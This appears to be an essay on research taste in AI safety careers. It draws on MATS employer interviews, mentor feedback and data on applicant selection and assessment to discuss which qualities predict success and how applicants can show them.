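A researcher can usually think of far more explanations and experiments than they have time to pursue. A student may spend hours stuck on a derivation that a professor works out in fifteen minutes, mostly because the professor has a better sense of what to try first.

Small differences in this judgement compound. Suppose a theorem takes four steps to prove, and a researcher picks the right move at each step 80 per cent of the time. An attempt then has about a 41 per cent chance of success (0.8 to the fourth power). Someone who picks the right move 60 per cent of the time has only a 13 per cent chance, so the first researcher succeeds about three times as often. If the proof took ten steps, it would be nearly eighteen times as often.

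This assumes that the steps are independent and that one wrong move ruins the attempt. It also leaves out speed. The first researcher needs 2.4 attempts on average and the second 7.7, so the second could catch up by working about three times as fast. AI that speeds up attempts might make taste less important where success is easy to recognise, as with a proof that a computer can check. Taste would matter more if AI produced a hundred experimental results and somebody had to decide which were evidence about whether a model is safe. Much of alignment research seems closer to this case.

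Research taste is slow to learn because feedback on it is slow. A researcher can often find out within days whether an experiment was well designed, but may need months to find out whether the project was worth doing. A scholar with eight weeks in Berkeley might see how one choice of project turned out, at most.

A mentor can help a scholar develop research taste faster. A large experiment may take a month, whereas a mentor can criticise ten ideas in an hour, and the scholar will learn more by guessing the verdict on each idea first. John Wentworth had scholars practise this by predicting his objections. Reading papers helps less, because researchers seldom publish the ideas that failed. People also tend to become confident in their taste well before it is good.

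### What employers told MATS

In early 2024 MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, about the kinds of researcher the field needed. It sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly, usually within an established research agenda. Connectors come up with new research directions, and Amplifiers make other people more productive by managing them or communicating their work.

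Most organisations wanted Iterators. Safety teams at the large AI companies had long backlogs of experiments, and small organisations usually had a founder whose ideas everyone else was testing. Organisations with ten to thirty staff were keenest on Amplifiers, and hardly anyone was looking for Connectors. But organisations that already have a leader aren't looking for another, so asking existing employers will understate the value of people who might start something new.

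These answers fit Wasil's list fairly well. Ethan Perez, who puts 70 per cent of the weight on getting ideas to work quickly, is a typical Iterator. Someone like him can make good use of machine learning skill and help from colleagues.

MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025 with 23 interviews of hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman, who conducted them, wrote up the results as impressions, not a quantitative study. Employers still preferred Iterators, but Teichman described research taste as perhaps "the most essential and elusive skill" to cultivate. He used the term to mean finding promising directions, giving projects a sensible scope and setting priorities without constant guidance.

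Employers wanted people who could do this largely because they were short of supervisors. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors, so organisations were hiring people who needed little supervision. Some complained that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well under close supervision.

AI was the other reason. Some teams at the leading AI companies told Teichman that the way they worked had completely changed in three years. Experienced engineers could recognise badly designed AI code, but junior engineers often accepted it and somebody had to rewrite it later. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years.

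Those are forecasts, and nobody knows how good these employers are at forecasting. A reader asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 findings had held up. The reply was that MATS had not specifically done so, but that the three types still seemed sound and the AI companies now wanted something closer to a mixture of Connector and Iterator.

Anthropic took a similar view when it advertised a paid research residency, for which applications closed on 22 November 2026. It argued that, as models improve, the most important ability in AI research is increasingly setting an agenda and judging which projects deserve the effort. The residency was for professors, technical founders and very senior engineers, paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, and Anthropic thought that such people often have this ability already. Even they will work on problems that Anthropic's own researchers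 have outlined. The notice is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic values in senior people, but little evidence of what it would want from a newcomer.

### Why the mentors answered differently

The mentors and the employers were judging people for different work. A mentor in 2022 could give a scholar a direction, or at least veto a bad one, so the scholar could rely largely on the mentor's taste for the summer. An employer with no supervisor available has to hire someone who already has research taste.

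This can't be the whole explanation, because some of the 2022 scholars had to find their own direction. The mentors complained that these scholars became discouraged when they didn't find one quickly. An employer might have attributed the same failure to poor taste, and Wasil might have too if the mentors had used that word.

The wording of the questions probably mattered less, because Wasil asked which important qualities most scholars lacked, and a mentor thinking about research taste could easily have mentioned it. Perhaps the mentors took its absence for granted, since hardly any beginner has it. They had also known their scholars for only a few months, too short a time to find out whether somebody chose the right project.

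The work has also changed. In 2022, a scholar had to write most of an experiment's code by hand, so a mentor would naturally notice who could do it. Now that AI writes much of that code, employers have good reason to care more about who chooses the experiment. But some researchers already put taste first in January 2024, when AI could do far less of the coding, and employers still mainly wanted Iterators at the end of 2025. The change explains the employers' forecasts better than it explains why the mentors didn't mention taste, which probably had more to do with the kind of job they had in mind. Somebody could test this by asking MATS's current mentors Wasil's three questions.

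Taste may also be less scarce than the employers suggest. Many senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, so they can use someone who carries one out quickly, even if the newcomer has poor taste. This argument will weaken if AI learns to carry out the ideas.

### The post as advice

Wasil was describing people whom MATS had already admitted, and did not offer the list as admission criteria. A few later forum posts link to the post, but it does not seem to have become standard reading for applicants.

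MATS's own account of its ideal applicant had little in common with Wasil's list. It described who was ready to start, whereas the mentors described who did well afterwards. In 2023 MATS still asked for much the same as in its summer 2022 call: knowledge of the field, technical research (ideally at postgraduate level) and strong motivation. Knowledge of the field comes closest to one of the five qualities, but a person can have it without a worked-out view of what would help.

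That difference matters more now because MATS accepts a much smaller share of applicants. The acceptance rate was 33 per cent in Summer 2022, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. By Summer 2025 it had fallen to 4.3 per cent, or about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage.

For the round that begins in January 2027, MATS first asked applicants for written answers, the names of two referees and a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. MATS therefore tests for something close to intelligence, which the mentors left out, before any mentor reads the application. Applicants for experimental work then take one or two assessments of research taste and technical implementation, and the coding assessment lasts three to five hours. Those who pass apply to particular streams, whose mentors may interview them or set more tests.

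MATS's stated requirements have moved in the same direction. In its announcement of the round, MATS welcomed technical researchers with no machine learning experience if they could show "strong reasoning and research potential". Its largest track is for experimental work, where MATS looks for people who can design experiments on AI models, repeat them quickly and tell which ones are worth running. They should also be able to explain why the work would reduce the risk from advanced AI, not just whether it would lead to a publication.

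Some mentors ask for more independence than that. One, who works on monitors for AI systems that scheme against their users, hopes that after a few weeks fellows (as MATS now calls its participants) will understand the project better than the mentor does. In MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting*, the mentors of a stream on how AI could leave people without economic power expect the best work to come from "self-directed fellows pursuing their own research taste". They still have to approve each project, so a fellow's taste has to partly match theirs.

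MATS still values the qualities in Wasil's list, though. In its advice for a round whose applications closed in January 2026, MATS said it was looking for people who would revise or abandon their first ideas, and who could work independently while seeking feedback strategically. It suggested that anyone who mainly wanted tightly defined tasks with clear answers should reconsider. The mentors told Wasil much the same about perseverance and resourcefulness, and an applicant who gets in would still benefit from reading the post before the first week.

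### What an application can show

Machine learning skill is the easiest of the five qualities to show, since an applicant can point to papers or published code and then take the coding test. Lacking it doesn't necessarily rule an applicant out. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is by an applicant who got into the OpenAI safety team's stream for Autumn 2026 with no machine learning experience on their résumé.

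A high coding score may also be less informative than applicants expect. An unsigned analysis of five rounds of selection data, apparently made for MATS (2026), recommends giving the CodeSignal coding test less weight. Its section *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that applicants with higher scores were more likely to be admitted in three rounds, but that among those admitted, scores correlated with mentors' later ratings at only −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02.

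Programming can still be useful. MATS had already used the scores to choose these people, so range restriction would weaken any correlation, and those who got in with low scores probably had other strengths. It makes sense for applicants to practise enough to pass, then spend their remaining time on something else.

A model of AI safety is also fairly easy to show, because an applicant can set it out in writing. MATS expects applicants to know the main accounts of how AI could cause harm, and encourages them to publish blog posts and research findings. An applicant could usefully name a particular danger, explain how it could arise and describe what an experiment could reveal about it. This takes more work than expressing concern about AI, but does not require access to a laboratory. How much the model counts depends on the stream, as many mentors now care more about whether a fellow can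 carry out research than about their views on AI risk.

Written answers show whether an applicant can write clearly, but the mentors' complaints about communication were mostly about badly run meetings. An interview is a better test because the applicant has to explain a project briefly and answer questions about it, but few applicants get that far. In Summer 2026, MATS used a language model to grade applications for experimental work, with 50 per cent of the overall score for research skills, 35 per cent for technical execution and only 15 per cent for soft skills.

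Perseverance and resourcefulness are the hardest to show, because anyone can claim them on a form. A finished independent project is better evidence, particularly if the applicant explains what went wrong and whom they asked for help. A referee who saw the work can confirm this. But Teichman's interviewees trusted researchers whose standards they knew and gave little weight to general academic praise, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". A newcomer without such a referee could find one through one of the smaller research programmes that MATS suggests. Reapplying also takes some perseverance. MATS doesn't count earlier rejections against anyone, and it regularly accepts people who have applied many times.

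Both qualities matter far more once a fellow has arrived. Several mentors in the current programme answer messages within a day and will arrange extra calls, so a fellow who gets stuck no longer has to wait for the next weekly meeting, but still has to message the mentor.

MATS has tried to test research taste directly by asking applicants to evaluate an imaginary research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took this test for Summer 2026. Mentors listed 47 per cent of those in the top grade as people they would like to work with, compared with 12 per cent of those in the bottom grade. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test was optional and those who took it had stronger applications on average than those who didn't. Mentors who saw the results may also have chosen people because of them, and the figures don't show who went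 on to do good research.

The assessors flagged 24 of the 393 test-takers for misusing AI tools. The flagged group's average score was 64.2, almost the same as the top grade's average of 64.4. If AI wrote their answers, it can already do well on a written test of taste. In that case, either the test fails to measure much of what employers mean by taste, or taste will protect junior researchers from automation less than employers expect.

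Even a careful reader of an application can tell rather little about how someone will do. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the information in applications accounted for 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings across three rounds. Each round had only 55 to 67 people, so some of this correlation would arise by chance. A rejection is therefore weak evidence about an applicant's ability to do research.

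Mentors scored fellows separately on domain skill, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but the four scores tended to rise and fall together. A single factor explained 60 to 70 per cent of the variation. A mentor who is pleased with a fellow may give them high scores on everything. If the mentors in 2022 judged their scholars in the same way, some of the five qualities may be different explanations of the same good impression.
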